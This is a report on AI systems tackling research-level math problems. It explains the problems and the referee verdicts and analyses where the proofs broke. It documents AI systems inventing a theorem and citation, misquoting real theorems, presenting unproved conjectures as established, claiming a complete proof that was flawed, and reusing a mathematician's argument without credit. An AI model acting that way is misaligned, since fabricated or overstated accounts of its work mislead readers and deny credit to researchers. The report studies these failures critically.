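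The formulas were new, but the methods were less so. For example, one lemma in ChatGPT's proof clearly uses Lentfer's work. Judging a combinatorial interpretation is also partly a matter of taste, since mathematicians want objects that seem to belong to the problem. The human answer was still the most natural by that standard, although ProofCouncil's was simpler.

The proofs were correct but tiring to read. ProofCouncil packed every step into one dense proof, while the UCLA harness explained even simple algebra, justifying one step with "because (d−1)−b=d−b−1."

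### P3: a partial answer to an open question

P3 is about coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The total weight of the coins that land heads has mean p. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total has a chance of at least p of reaching its mean, whatever the weights.

Some values of p are easy to rule out. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, a single head gives a total of 1/3, so at least two coins must land heads. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. The same weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. For p between 1/2 and 1, two equal weights are enough, because both coins must land heads, and the chance of that is p², which is less than p.

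The inequality holds at p = 1/2 because heads and tails are then interchangeable. The difficult range is from 0 to 1/3. At p = 1/3, three equal weights need at least one head, which has a probability of about 70%. For p just above 1/3, they need at least two, and the probability falls to about 26%. Milojević and Sudakov (2026) conjecture in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean* that the inequality holds for all p up to 1/3.

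Noga Alon and three co-authors had already proved the case where p is 1/k for a whole number k. For p = 1/4, suppose each weight is placed in one of four boxes at random. The totals in the boxes add up to 1, so at least one box must contain 1/4 or more. Each box receives each weight with probability 1/4, so its total has the same distribution as the coin total. The four boxes are equally likely to reach 1/4, and at least one always does, so each must have at least a 1/4 chance of reaching it.

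Milojević and Sudakov extend this to other fractions by choosing several boxes. For p = 3/13, they throw the weights into 13 boxes and pick three at random. The combined total again behaves like the coin total. They then have to show that at least 3/13 of the possible choices have a total of 3/13 or more. Subtracting 1/13 from each box's total gives 13 numbers that add up to zero, and the question becomes how many sets of three add up to zero or more.

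The Manickam–Miklós–Singhi (MMS) conjecture predicts an answer to this kind of question. If n numbers add up to zero and n is at least 4k, it predicts that at least (n−1 choose k−1) of the sets of k numbers have a nonnegative sum. With 13 numbers in sets of three, that is 66 of the 286 sets, or exactly 3/13. The conjecture is still open in general, but Pokrovskiy's *A linear bound on the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi Conjecture* (2013) proves it when n is at least about 10⁴⁶ times k. The authors use this to prove their result for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, first for fractions and then, by a limiting argument, for the other values of p.

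The authors considered the connection the main novelty and called it unexpected. Sudakov was well placed to notice it because he, Alon and Huang had already linked the MMS conjecture to the chance that a random sum exceeds its mean by a given amount (*Nonnegative k-sums, fractional covers, and probability of small deviations*, 2011).

ProofCouncil found the counterexamples for p above 1/3 and proved the inequality for p = 1/k, then for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. Its main tool was a test based on coloring, which is a case of the MMS problem after a trivial change of scale. It did not make this connection, which would have let it cite Pokrovskiy and obtain the authors' result as well.

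| Value of p | ProofCouncil | Milojević and Sudakov |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1/3 and 1, except 1/2 | Inequality fails | Inequality fails |
| 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, ... | Proved | Already known |
| 2/7, 2/9, 2/11, ... | Proved | Not discussed separately |
| Every value up to 10⁻⁴⁶ | Only values of the form 1/k or 2/k | Proved |
| 0.3 | Not settled | Not settled |

When k is even, 2/k equals 1 divided by a whole number, so only odd k add anything. The referees thought this family was new, but most of it would have followed quickly from the MMS connection, because mathematicians had already proved the MMS conjecture for sets of two numbers when n is at least 8. The exception is 2/7, because even a complete proof of the conjecture in its usual form would cover p only up to 1/4.

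So calling P3 "solved" is a stretch. The problem asked for which p the inequality holds, and neither ProofCouncil nor the authors determined whether it holds at 0.3. Each partial answer includes values that the other doesn't. The authors cover an entire interval, but it is short and its values of p are too small for any real coin, while ProofCouncil covers scattered values of ordinary size. ProofCouncil's answer passed as a correct partial answer with something new in it.

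Extending Milojević and Sudakov's method to 1/3 would require more than the usual MMS conjecture, which is false for some n only slightly larger than 3k. They suggest a narrower version that might be true. Their proof can use far more boxes than weights, which leaves nearly all the boxes empty, so only a few of the numbers are positive after the subtraction. The narrower version covers only lists of this kind, so it excludes the known counterexample, in which all but three of the numbers are positive. This version would settle P3, but it is also unproved.

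Ling (2026), in *On Samuels' Conjecture*, has since proved a related conjecture from the 1960s after discussing the mathematics with GPT-5.6 Sol. Samuels' conjecture concerns how likely a sum of independent nonnegative quantities is to reach a level above its mean. The result doesn't settle P3, because it gives an upper bound on the chance of reaching a level, while P3 needs a lower bound. Milojević and Sudakov had already explained that a proof would not lead directly to an answer to their question.

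### P5: a new proof about a random heat equation

The most impressive answer of the test was to P5. The equation in this problem can be pictured as describing the temperature along a thin rod whose ends stay at zero. Heat spreads from warmer places to cooler ones, which smooths out the temperature, while random noise disturbs it at every point and every moment. The equation also has a drift, a force that pushes the temperature upward wherever it is exactly zero. This force is a Dirac delta function, which is infinitely high and infinitely narrow but has a total area of 1.

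A random system like this may settle into a statistical equilibrium, called an invariant measure. This is a probability distribution over temperature profiles. If you draw the starting profile from this distribution, the profile at any later time has the same distribution. The problem was to prove or disprove that the equation has at most one invariant measure, and the statement is true.

Bounebache and Zambotti had shown in 2011 that an equilibrium exists. Without the upward push, the equilibrium is a Gaussian distribution, the analogue of a bell curve for entire profiles. The push multiplies the likelihood of each profile by a factor that increases with how much of the rod the profile is positive along, from 1 if it is never positive to e², or about 7.4, if it is positive everywhere. Because this factor is never zero or infinite, the distributions with and without the push assign probability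 zero to the same sets of profiles. *From skew to reflected SPDEs*, a later paper on the same equation, calls them "equivalent" in this sense.

#### Why the usual methods fail

A system could have two equilibria if its possible states split into two regions and it never moved between them. One standard way to rule this out uses the strong Feller property. Roughly, this means that the noise blurs the starting state enough that a small change in that state only slightly changes the probability of any later event. Known proofs of the property need a drift less singular than a delta function, and Bounebache and Zambotti commented that proving it here seemed out of reach.

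Another standard tool is Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process that has a drift with the same process without one. The difference between them depends on the square of the drift, added up over space and time. A delta function has no meaningful square. You can approximate it by a narrow bell curve with an area of 1, but halving the curve's width doubles the area under its square, so the comparison fails as the approximation improves.

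Butkovsky, Mattingly and Zambotti avoided this problem by proving a weaker property, the asymptotic strong Feller property, in which the starting state has to stop mattering only in the long run. They also used asymptotic coupling, which compares two copies of the system that start from different profiles and gradually come together. Both methods needed extra estimates to handle the drift. According to Mattingly, some of the authors had the idea for the equilibrium and others knew how to prove the estimates.

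#### How ProofCouncil's proof works

ProofCouncil found a way to use Girsanov's theorem after all. The first lemma in its proof controls the drift with Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma. The upward push is infinite when the temperature is zero, but noise immediately moves the temperature away from zero, so the push accumulated over time can be finite. The sewing lemma makes it possible to calculate with such accumulated effects.

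The idea is to cut a stretch of time into many short pieces of length h. At the start of each piece, use what has happened so far to estimate the push during that piece, then add up the estimates. Each estimate has a predictable error and a random one. For the total to converge, it is enough for the predictable error to be no larger than about h^(1+ε) and the random error no larger than about h^(1/2+ε), where ε is some small positive number. (Strictly, these conditions apply to the difference between estimating a piece all at once and estimating it in two parts.)

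There are about 1/h pieces. Predictable errors can all point the same way, so their total may be as large as 1/h times h^(1+ε), which is h^ε. Random errors mostly cancel, just as 10,000 coin tosses usually leave heads and tails only about 100 apart. Their total grows with the square root of the number of pieces, so it is about h^(−1/2) times h^(1/2+ε), which is also h^ε. Both totals go to zero as the pieces get shorter. Without the cancellation, each random error would have to be as small as a predictable one, about h^(1+ε).

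The difficult part is choosing estimates that satisfy these conditions, and the referees noted that ProofCouncil had carefully chosen how to split up time. The lemma allowed it to treat the drift as a small disturbance of the equation without it. Girsanov's theorem then gave a bound on relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

If the relative entropy is finite, the first distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the second, meaning that any event with probability zero under the second also has probability zero under the first. ProofCouncil proved this for the temperature profile at a finite time, compared with the Gaussian equilibrium of the equation without the push. Its result holds for every starting profile, whereas ChatGPT's rejected answer relied on a theorem that allows exceptions.

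The rest of the argument is classical. Any equilibrium of the P5 equation must also be absolutely continuous with respect to the Gaussian one. Two separate equilibria would have to be concentrated on sets of profiles that don't overlap. But the known equilibrium covers the whole space, apart from sets of probability zero, and standard results show that it doesn't split into smaller ones, so it is the only equilibrium.

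#### What was new about it

Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil's intermediate result was somewhat stronger than the human one. Suppose, for example, that one part of a system receives no noise and its value halves every second. Two copies that start with different values in that part get closer together, so the starting value stops mattering in the long run, but an exact measurement at any finite time would still reveal where each copy began. The asymptotic property in the human proof allows this, but ProofCouncil proved absolute continuity from every starting point with respect to one fixed distribution, which rules it out. ProofCouncil therefore proved something about the P5 equation at a finite time that the human proof did not establish.

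The ingredients were fairly well known. The authors' proof also used stochastic sewing, though in a different way, and the problem statement cited a paper that Lê had co-written. *Uniqueness for stochastic differential equations in Hilbert spaces with irregular drift* (2025) had applied the method to other random heat equations. *From skew to reflected SPDEs* (2026) explains that the method doesn't work for every equation of this type, because it depends on writing the drift as the accumulated effect of a fixed function, or generalized function, of the solution. That is possible in P5, but in the paper the method could not be applied in the same way when the push became infinitely strong.

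Still, much of mathematical research consists of combining known tools in ways that specialists hadn't. ProofCouncil also found its proof in less than a day, while working on the other problems, whereas the authors took four to five weeks.

The referees suggested changes only to the presentation. They wanted ProofCouncil to define some notation it had left undefined and to explain why the first lemma mattered before proving it.

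## The wrong proofs and where they broke

Twenty-two of the 39 answers failed, and 12 of those were attempts at the three problems that no system solved. On P4 the systems lacked the main idea. On P10 two systems had a workable strategy but couldn't carry it out. P8 falls between these two cases.

### P4: stretching a thin box over a thicker one

Guth's problem involves two four-dimensional boxes, R and S, and a map from R to S. The map has to send the boundary of R to the boundary of S and cover S exactly once, after any folds cancel out. It must never increase the area of a surface inside R, but it can stretch lengths. For example, it can stretch one direction tenfold if it shrinks the other three tenfold, because a small square then either keeps its area or loses some.

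Guth asked for a proof that if the shortest side of R is much shorter than the shortest side of S, then R must be large in at least one of two ways. Either the product of its two longest sides is at least comparable to that of S, or its volume is larger than S's by a factor of roughly √(S₃/S₂), where S₂ and S₃ are the middle two sides of S. If S has sides of 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000, the factor is about 100. It is easy to show that R needs at least as much volume as S, because a map that never increases areas can't increase volumes either, but the extra factor is hard to prove.

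Guth's proof removes a flat rectangle from S, and removes from R the surface that the map sends to that rectangle. What remains has holes, and topological invariants record how the map wraps around them. These invariants imply that any three-dimensional region bounded by the surface in R has a large volume. The surface must therefore have a large area, just as a loop of wire that needs a large soap film must be long, and the estimate follows. Guth's main new idea was a way to distinguish the problem from an easier, solved one in which only part of R has to cover S.

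No system found that idea. ProofCouncil came closest, and the first half of its answer went beyond the existing literature. One referee quoted by Abouzaid and colleagues said it had some of Guth's ideas "but not the most novel idea in the solution." The answer ended by reducing the problem to a complicated inequality, without giving any reason to think the inequality was true or easier to prove. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Its answer included an estimate about filling surfaces that also appears in Guth's proof, but didn't use it. ChatGPT and Momus made no real progress.

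### P8: turning an order upside down

A matroid is an abstract record of which elements in a collection depend on others, the way one vector can be a combination of others. Its flats are the subsets that contain everything that depends on them, and they behave somewhat like lines and planes. In three-dimensional space, you can swap each line through the origin with the plane perpendicular to it. This reverses inclusion, so if a line lies in a plane, the plane's partner lies in the line's partner. P8 starts with a matroid whose flats have a symmetry of this kind.

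Each flat also corresponds to a tropical linear space, a shape made of flat polyhedral pieces that shares many properties with an ordinary line or plane. These spaces usually far outnumber the flats. Payne and Wang asked whether the symmetry extends to all the tropical linear spaces inside the one that the matroid defines, and it does. A solver has to realize that the symmetry extends, construct the extension, and check that it always turns a space of the right kind into another one. The human proof describes each space by a function on the flats, where the original symmetry acts.

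ProofCouncil got through the first two steps. It had a formula, but instead of doing the check, it relied on a claim that its sources didn't support. The UCLA answer earned the best verdict of the four, major revisions. Two of its lemmas had large gaps or explanations that the referees couldn't follow, but the referees thought an expert could build a complete proof from its ideas with substantial effort. ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph. Momus tried to prove that the answer was no, and some of its sentences made no sense to the referees.

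Payne and Wang had predicted that the check would be the harder step for AI, and they were right.

### P10: a known strategy in a harder language

A von Neumann algebra is a collection of operators, which are like matrices with infinitely many rows and columns. P10 uses a graph to combine smaller algebras into a large one. Each vertex has its own algebra. If an edge joins two vertices, elements of one algebra commute with elements of the other, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Otherwise the two algebras are unrelated.

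The problem is to prove that the large algebra is "properly proximal," which very roughly means that there is no consistent way to average over its behavior at infinity. The graph must have at least three vertices, and it must not split into two groups with every vertex in one joined to every vertex in the other. A path of three vertices is not allowed, for example, because the middle vertex forms one group and the two ends form the other. Each small algebra must also satisfy a mild condition.

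For each vertex, the human proof cuts the large algebra into two overlapping pieces. Each cut establishes the property except on a leftover part associated with that vertex and its neighbors. The subtle step is showing that the leftover parts have almost nothing in common, so the cuts together cover the whole algebra. The strategy comes from the 2024 argument about groups, but not everything true of groups carries over, because certain maps that are plentiful for groups don't exist for von Neumann algebras.

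ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both had a sound overall approach but received verdicts of major revisions. ProofCouncil left out part of one definition, and its calculations were confusing and lacked justification. ChatGPT cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. One referee agreed that the approach works but wrote that this was "by no means obvious or routine." The UCLA and Momus answers didn't address the actual problem.

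### Invented theorems and definitions

Momus's proof for P10 used a made-up definition of proper proximality. The definition was plainly wrong, so the rest of the proof was about some other property. The paper cited for it dates from before anyone had defined the concept for the algebras in the problem. A mistake like this is bad but easy to catch, since any specialist knows the definition and the paper's date alone is suspicious.

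ChatGPT's answer to P4 contains the most blatant fabrication. It states a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially equivalent to the problem and attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such statement. One referee wrote that the answer "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated." The deduction is valid, so a reader can find the error only by checking Guth's paper or already knowing its contents.

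### Real theorems and open conjectures

Misquoting a real theorem is harder to catch. To solve P5, ChatGPT had to show that a random heat equation has only one equilibrium. It correctly proved that one exists, then used a theorem about the equation's resolvent, a weighted average of the system's future behavior. Under the theorem, for almost every starting profile, this average gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero in the known equilibrium. ChatGPT quoted the theorem as true for every starting profile.

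"Almost every" allows exceptions, as long as the exceptional profiles together have probability zero in the known equilibrium. But a separate second equilibrium would consist entirely of profiles from such a set. The real theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a second equilibrium exists, while ChatGPT's version would rule one out. ChatGPT called this property the "key point" in its answer, then got it from the misquoted theorem.

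On P3, the problem about weighted coins, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT presented unproved claims as known results. ChatGPT tried to reduce arbitrary weights to equal ones, which would leave a calculation about the number of heads. Its two main lemmas were a comparison between weighted and equally weighted coins and an estimate for the equally weighted case. The UCLA answer relied on a similar comparison and estimate. Neither answer's lemmas seem to appear in the papers it cited.

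The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA comparison. ChatGPT's comparison is slightly stronger than a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture that limited the human answer to P3. The rest of ChatGPT's argument appeared correct, and the UCLA answer correctly ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The two systems share a base model and made nearly the same mistake, so the UCLA harness's extra rounds didn't fix it.

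The referees flagged incorrect citations in about 10 of the 22 failed answers but in only three of the 17 that passed. In the passing answers, these were mostly errors of attribution. In the failed ones, the citation often stood in for a missing part of the proof, as it did in all five of ChatGPT's failures (P3, P4, P5, P8 and P10). OpenAI's prompt allowed a careful citation in place of a proof, and the model gave a citation when it couldn't produce the proof. Castelvecchi notes that the systems hallucinated even when explicitly instructed to check references.

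### Wrong answers and a failed scaling check

Four problems (P1, P5, P7 and P8) asked whether something is true, and Momus argued for the wrong side on P1 and P8. On P1 it tried to prove that no structure with the required properties exists. It added an unnecessary assumption and spent most of the answer verifying it. On P3 Momus proved the inequality for p = 1/k, a case that was already known, and then conjectured that it holds for no other p except zero. ProofCouncil's proof for p = 2/7 disproves this conjecture.

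Human mathematicians also start on the wrong side, as Sarkar and his co-authors did on P7. They changed course, while Momus submitted its attempts as answers.

Momus's answer to P4 failed a scaling check that takes about a minute. If you enlarge both boxes by a factor c, you can enlarge the map along with them, and it still never increases areas. A general inequality about such maps must therefore still hold after the boxes are enlarged. Guth's inequality passes this check because the volume of R and the quantity he compares it with, S₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄, both grow by a factor of c⁴, since the exponents add up to 4.

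On the first page of its answer, Momus stated two inequalities whose sides grow at different rates. When the boxes are scaled by a factor of c, the left sides grow by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so doubling the boxes multiplies the left by 16 and the right by 32. Such an inequality may hold for boxes of one size, but it must fail for boxes that are large enough or small enough, depending on which way it points. One referee gave Momus some credit because the answer "seemed to realize that it went astray."

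### Careful on the easy parts

Many of the failed proofs were thorough where the mathematics was routine and vague where it was hard. On P8, for example, ChatGPT treated the easy material at length, but for the crucial claim it only appealed to standard arguments, which aren't enough, and cited several important works that have nothing to do with the claim. On P6, Momus divided the proof into cases and solved an easy one. The referees found no errors until the end, where the proof used an unjustified claim to conclude that the whole problem was solved. On P9, where the task was to find a formula, Momus offered only a strategy for finding one, with poorly connected steps and phrases such as evaluating a "ring at a vector space."

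Human mathematicians usually skip what their readers know and spend pages on the new step, so the amount of detail helps a referee find the difficulty. In these answers the amount of detail was misleading, and the best place to look for a mistake was often a major claim with a very short justification.

One explanation for this pattern is that textbooks and papers contain many versions of a routine argument, so a model can reproduce one at any length. They don't contain the hard step in a new problem, but mathematicians often write "by standard arguments," and a model can reproduce that phrase instead. The June test can't confirm this explanation because it recorded only what the systems wrote, not why they wrote it.

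An earlier study, *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026), found a similar problem in answers to the February questions. It sorted the failures into four groups: invented citations, unproved claims presented as background knowledge, answers to an easier question, and correct local steps that nobody had shown to fit together. None of the eight proofs it examined by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, contained a confirmed fake citation, but all eight relied on at least one important claim without justifying it. In one proof, a false statement appears as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory," although that statement was exactly what the question was testing.

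Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a model whether the claim needs a proof. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. In most of the proofs it missed, the model had applied a real result in a setting where it doesn't hold, without using any such phrase. They suspected that stronger models would make this mistake more often. ChatGPT's error on P5 fits that prediction, though eight proofs from one weak model are little evidence for it. The invented theorem on P4 also shows that models still made up citations.

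### Answers that admitted their gaps

Apart from the answers to P2, the editors describe three of the failed answers as openly partial:

- **ProofCouncil on P4** made it very clear that it had not proved the main result.
- **The UCLA harness on P5** proved that a known equilibrium really is one, then listed conditions that would make it the only one. It acknowledged that it had not shown that the equation meets any of them.
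- **Momus on P5** also constructed an equilibrium by known methods and was open about the large gaps in the rest of the argument.

Only ProofCouncil's answer contained anything new, but all three were easier to deal with than a false claim of success because they stated their gaps. A reader can look at the gap, decide whether the rest is useful and stop there. ChatGPT claimed a "complete and unconditional" proof of P5, so a reader has to find the error before rejecting it, or check every step and cited theorem before accepting it.

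The June grading did not reward candor, although a mathematician working on P4 might want to read the first half of ProofCouncil's attempt. Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that the October round's evaluation included the burden of reading an incorrect proof.

Unlike ChatGPT's instructions, ProofCouncil's encouraged this kind of honesty. The prompt that Schmitt and colleagues published requires ProofCouncil to explain, for each gap, what is missing, where it occurs, what it has tried and what would close it. An answer that honestly lists its gaps still isn't ready to submit as complete. The instructions also work only for gaps the system notices, and on P8 ProofCouncil missed the crucial one.

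### Why three problems stayed unsolved

Schmitt told Castelvecchi that, based on his team's preliminary look at the three problems, the systems were in some cases missing "one more critical and unexpected idea" that the human proof uses to close the last gap. In others, he said, they had the right overall structure but failed to work out all the details.

The first explanation fits P4 well. ProofCouncil spent more on P4 than on any other problem and still missed Guth's new idea. The second fits P10, where one referee thought an expert could repair ProofCouncil's proof in a week or less. P8 is harder to classify. ProofCouncil had a formula and lacked only a verification, but the referees expected that verification to take substantial work.

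Williams's explanation, distance from the published literature, can't be complete. It fits P4 better than P10, and all four systems solved P7 even though its definition appeared completely new.

P2 and P10 could both be solved by translating a known proof into a new setting. Three systems did this for P2, where Schwartz's original proof uses mostly undergraduate mathematics and the new version needs only ordinary geometry. P10 required a translation into a highly technical theory in which familiar steps stop working. The difficulty of adapting a known proof may matter as much as whether one exists, but three unsolved problems are too few to test either idea.

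Later results, judged only by AI models, suggest that the three problems were not equally hard for AI. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared their newer harness, Ansatz, with three other AI setups on the June problems. Ansatz and one of the others, Danus, both passed P8, but only Ansatz passed P4 and P10.

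## Missing credit to earlier mathematicians

Referees flagged a citation problem in 11 of the 17 answers that passed, usually a missing reference to earlier work. The clearest cases were on P2, where two systems closely followed a published proof without mentioning it.

### The shortest paper Moebius band

To make a paper Moebius band, you give a strip a half twist and tape the ends together. This is easy with a long strip but hard with a short, wide one. If the strip is 1 unit wide and λ units long, how small can λ be?

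The shortest design uses a strip of length √3, about 1.73. You fold in the two ends to make a rhombus, then fold the rhombus in half so that the ends meet. This flat triangle is only a limiting case, because the question concerns paper that curves smoothly and doesn't pass through itself. Without the smoothness condition, you could pleat any strip into a thin ribbon and twist that. In 1977 Ben Halpern and Charles Weaver proved that λ must exceed π/2, about 1.57, by some unspecified amount. They conjectured that it must exceed √3, and Schwartz proved this in *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band* (2023).

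Straight segments, which Schwartz calls bends, run across the band from edge to edge and fill it. He first proves that two of the bends form a "T-pattern," which means they lie in one plane at right angles without touching. For each pair of bends, he computes two numbers that are both zero only if the pair forms a T-pattern. Swapping the bends reverses the sign of both numbers because of the twist in the band. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a classical result in topology, then guarantees that both numbers are zero for some pair.

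The rest is close to high-school geometry. Schwartz calls the crossbar of the T pattern T and the stem B. Cutting the band along T and flattening it gives a trapezoid. Its parallel sides, H and D, have a total length of 2λ. If the ends of T are a distance t apart along the strip, T has length √(1+t²) and D is 2t longer than H. In the twisted band:

- H joins the two ends of T, so it is at least √(1+t²) long.
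- D also joins the ends of T, but it passes through the far end of B, more than 1 unit from the line of T. That detour makes it longer than √(5+t²).

Adding these gives 2λ > √(1+t²) + √(5+t²). Since H is 2t shorter than D, 2λ is also greater than 2√(5+t²) − 2t. The first bound rises with t and the second falls. They meet at t = 1/√3, where both give λ > √3, and for any other t one of them gives a stronger bound.

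The argument is short, but Schwartz worked on the problem on and off for about four years. In an earlier paper he made what he now calls "an idiotic mistake" by claiming that cutting the band open gives a parallelogram, when it gives a trapezoid.

### The version for AI

P2 replaces the paper with a strip of triangles that can stretch and shrink. Each triangle has one side along an edge of the strip and two that run across to the other edge. Placing the strip in space must shorten the first side and lengthen the other two. The problem is to prove that √3 is still the exact limit, which means ruling out shorter bands and constructing bands that come as close to √3 as you like.

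Schwartz's theorem covers only bands that keep every length unchanged, so a system couldn't simply quote it. He wrote in his pre-registered statement that to use his proof, an AI would have to recognize that his paper was relevant, understand it and "translate everything into a different category of maps." He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his.

But for a solver who knows the paper, the change is easier to handle than it looks. The geometric argument needs T and B to be long enough and the edges H and D not to be too long, so every inequality still holds if the crossing segments grow and the edges shrink. Triangulated bands weren't new either. Schwartz had already used triangles with their corners on the edges in an earlier paper, *On The Optimal Paper Moebius Band* (2020), though those triangles kept their lengths.

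### What the systems did with it

ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT all adapted Schwartz's argument to the new setting. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, 2A reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H without citing him. 2B contained his argument "in lightly disguised form," with the same four labels. Its bibliography listed two papers on Moebius bands, from 1930 and 1962, but not his.

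In 2C, ChatGPT cited Schwartz only as background for the construction, although its proof of the lower bound closely followed his. It also credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth band in 1930, but his band is not smooth enough to count. Halpern and Weaver gave the first one that was.

The labels are the best evidence of copying. The terms alone could have come from several places, since *Paper Moebius Bands with T Patterns* (Schwartz, 2020) already used both. But nothing in the problem suggests calling the sides of a trapezoid H and D, and Schwartz had called the two bends β₁ and β₂ in *On The Optimal Paper Moebius Band*. Two systems are very unlikely to have used the same four letters without drawing on his later paper or something derived from it.

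The other half of 2A was new. ProofCouncil built a band out of six triangles, which surprised the referees and impressed them once they had worked it out without any figures. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT approximated a known smooth band with triangles, and the referees found the UCLA version inelegant.

Momus was the only system to credit Schwartz for the lower bound, but its answer failed. It applied his theorem to the stretchable triangles, which the theorem does not cover. Schwartz had worded the problem to block this shortcut. Momus gave only a vague idea for the construction and described its solution as partial.

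Abouzaid and colleagues write that "several" solutions borrowed from Schwartz without citing his paper, and Williams also said "several" to Castelvecchi. The editors' summaries of the four answers indicate that two did this.

### Turetsky's technique and P1

On P1, the referees suspected that the UCLA harness and ChatGPT had used one of Dan Turetsky's techniques without acknowledging it. In *Coding in the automorphism group of a computably categorical structure* (2019), Turetsky builds a structure around a branching tree. A symmetry that moves certain elements yields an infinite path through the tree, and a symmetry can be computed from any such path. A mathematician can therefore design the tree to control which symmetries exist and how hard they are to compute. This is useful for P1, which requires a structure whose symmetries are all computable but have no uniform simple definition.

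Neither AI answer mentions Turetsky. The referees named three papers that both answers should have cited: his and two that use his technique. One of those two, *Degrees of categoricity and treeable degrees* (2022) by Barbara Csima and Dino Rossegger, cites the exact claim and corollary of Turetsky's that it adapts.

The evidence is weaker here than on P2. One referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had been exposed to Turetsky's work, partly because the title of his paper shares keywords with the problem. The editors don't mention any copied notation. The resemblance between the two answers is little extra evidence, since both came from GPT-5.5 Pro. Kolda had better evidence in February, as she describes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Models from two different companies solved her problem with the same technique, which was not in her own proof, and neither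 gave a source. This made her suspect a published result, and she had to track it down herself.

### Missing and wrong references

The table counts the citation problems that Abouzaid and colleagues list for each answer, together with the invented theorem in 4C. An answer with both kinds of problem appears in both columns.

| System | Answers | Missing references | Wrong references | Either kind |
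|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| UCLA harness | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Momus | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

These are minimum counts. They leave out 7B, for example, which the editors criticized for implying that a standard theorem was due to the author of a textbook.

ChatGPT had far more wrong references than the two harnesses built on the same model, so the harnesses' checking probably removed some. But all three systems had four answers each with missing references. That would make sense if the checking only involves looking up the papers an answer cites, since this wouldn't reveal missing citations.

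Missing references were more common in answers that passed (ten of 17) than in those that failed (five of 22), the reverse of the pattern for wrong references. A correct proof often contains more that should be credited to earlier work. Momus's low count doesn't show better scholarship, because many of its answers contained little that needed crediting, and 9D had no bibliography.

The cases of missing credit vary widely in seriousness. In 9A, the bibliography lists the right papers, but the text never refers to them and describes recent results as "standard." In 9B, the UCLA harness apparently missed a paper that would have shortened its proof, so copying is very unlikely. In 3D, however, Momus directly repeated a published argument by Alon and three co-authors without naming them.

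Moskowitz reports that all the systems had instructions to cite their sources. But OpenAI's prompt allows either a proof or a citation for each step, so a model can comply with it by rewriting Schwartz's proof in full without naming him. The prompt ends with an instruction to meet the standards of scholarship found in the mathematical literature, but this is much vaguer.

The borrowed proofs still passed because, under the editors' rule, a correct proof can't fail for bad citations. If 2A and 2B had failed for that reason, ProofCouncil would have been left with five problems and the UCLA harness with four. If 1B and 1C had failed too, the UCLA harness would have dropped to three and ChatGPT to four.

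### Is it plagiarism?

The organizers avoid a direct accusation. Abouzaid and colleagues write that such a submission from a human "would have been flagged for plagiarism," and Williams told Scientific American, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." She hopes mathematicians will press AI companies to make their products conform to scientific ethics.

Whether a model's output can count as plagiarism depends on whether plagiarism requires knowledge. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines describe it as the "knowing presentation of another person's mathematical discovery as one's own." The society's *Authorial Integrity Policy* also quotes a broader definition from the US National Science Foundation, which covers any use of another person's ideas or words without appropriate credit. 2A and 2B meet the broader definition. Applying the narrower one would require establishing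 whether the presentation was "knowing".

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) proposes the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that results from how models generate text, regardless of anyone's intent. The term describes the P2 answers well. But Mossel also presents reasoning and plagiarism as competing explanations of what a model does, and both were present on P2. Adapting the proof to stretchable triangles took some reasoning, and the six-triangle band was new. Schwartz still deserved credit, as he would have if a student had done the same work.

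Responsibility is clearer once a person publishes the result. Under the European Mathematical Society's *EMS Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication*, authors should carefully check whether their results are new and give all appropriate attributions. A mathematician who published 2A without looking for earlier work would fall short of that standard, even if they had never heard of Schwartz. As Mossel describes, this can happen when a user asks a model whether a result is known, the model reports that its search found nothing, and the user announces the result as new.

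Nobody presented the June answers as research papers under their own name. But in August OpenAI published ten results from a new model. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University accused the company of effectively plagiarizing his work. The proof of one result, about packing balls in high dimensions, relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge objected to the publicity for another of the ten results but thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in it.

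### What the logs can show

A system could have read Schwartz's paper during the June run or learned it in training. In the first case, a harness can help fix the problem by recording every paper it downloads and checking that the answer credits the ones it used. Material from training is harder to trace because, as Mossel explains, models keep no record linking the text they produce to the documents it came from.

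The paper had been online since 2023 and the systems could download PDFs, so they could have encountered it either in training or during the test. ChatGPT's large input on P2, about 100,000 tokens, suggests that it looked something up, but the count doesn't show what. A download record would show that a system had opened the paper, but the lack of one would prove little, because First Proof couldn't see what happened on OpenAI's servers. No one outside the company can search the training data either. Mossel considers that data the most important evidence in disputes like this and notes that none of the major commercial models come with it.

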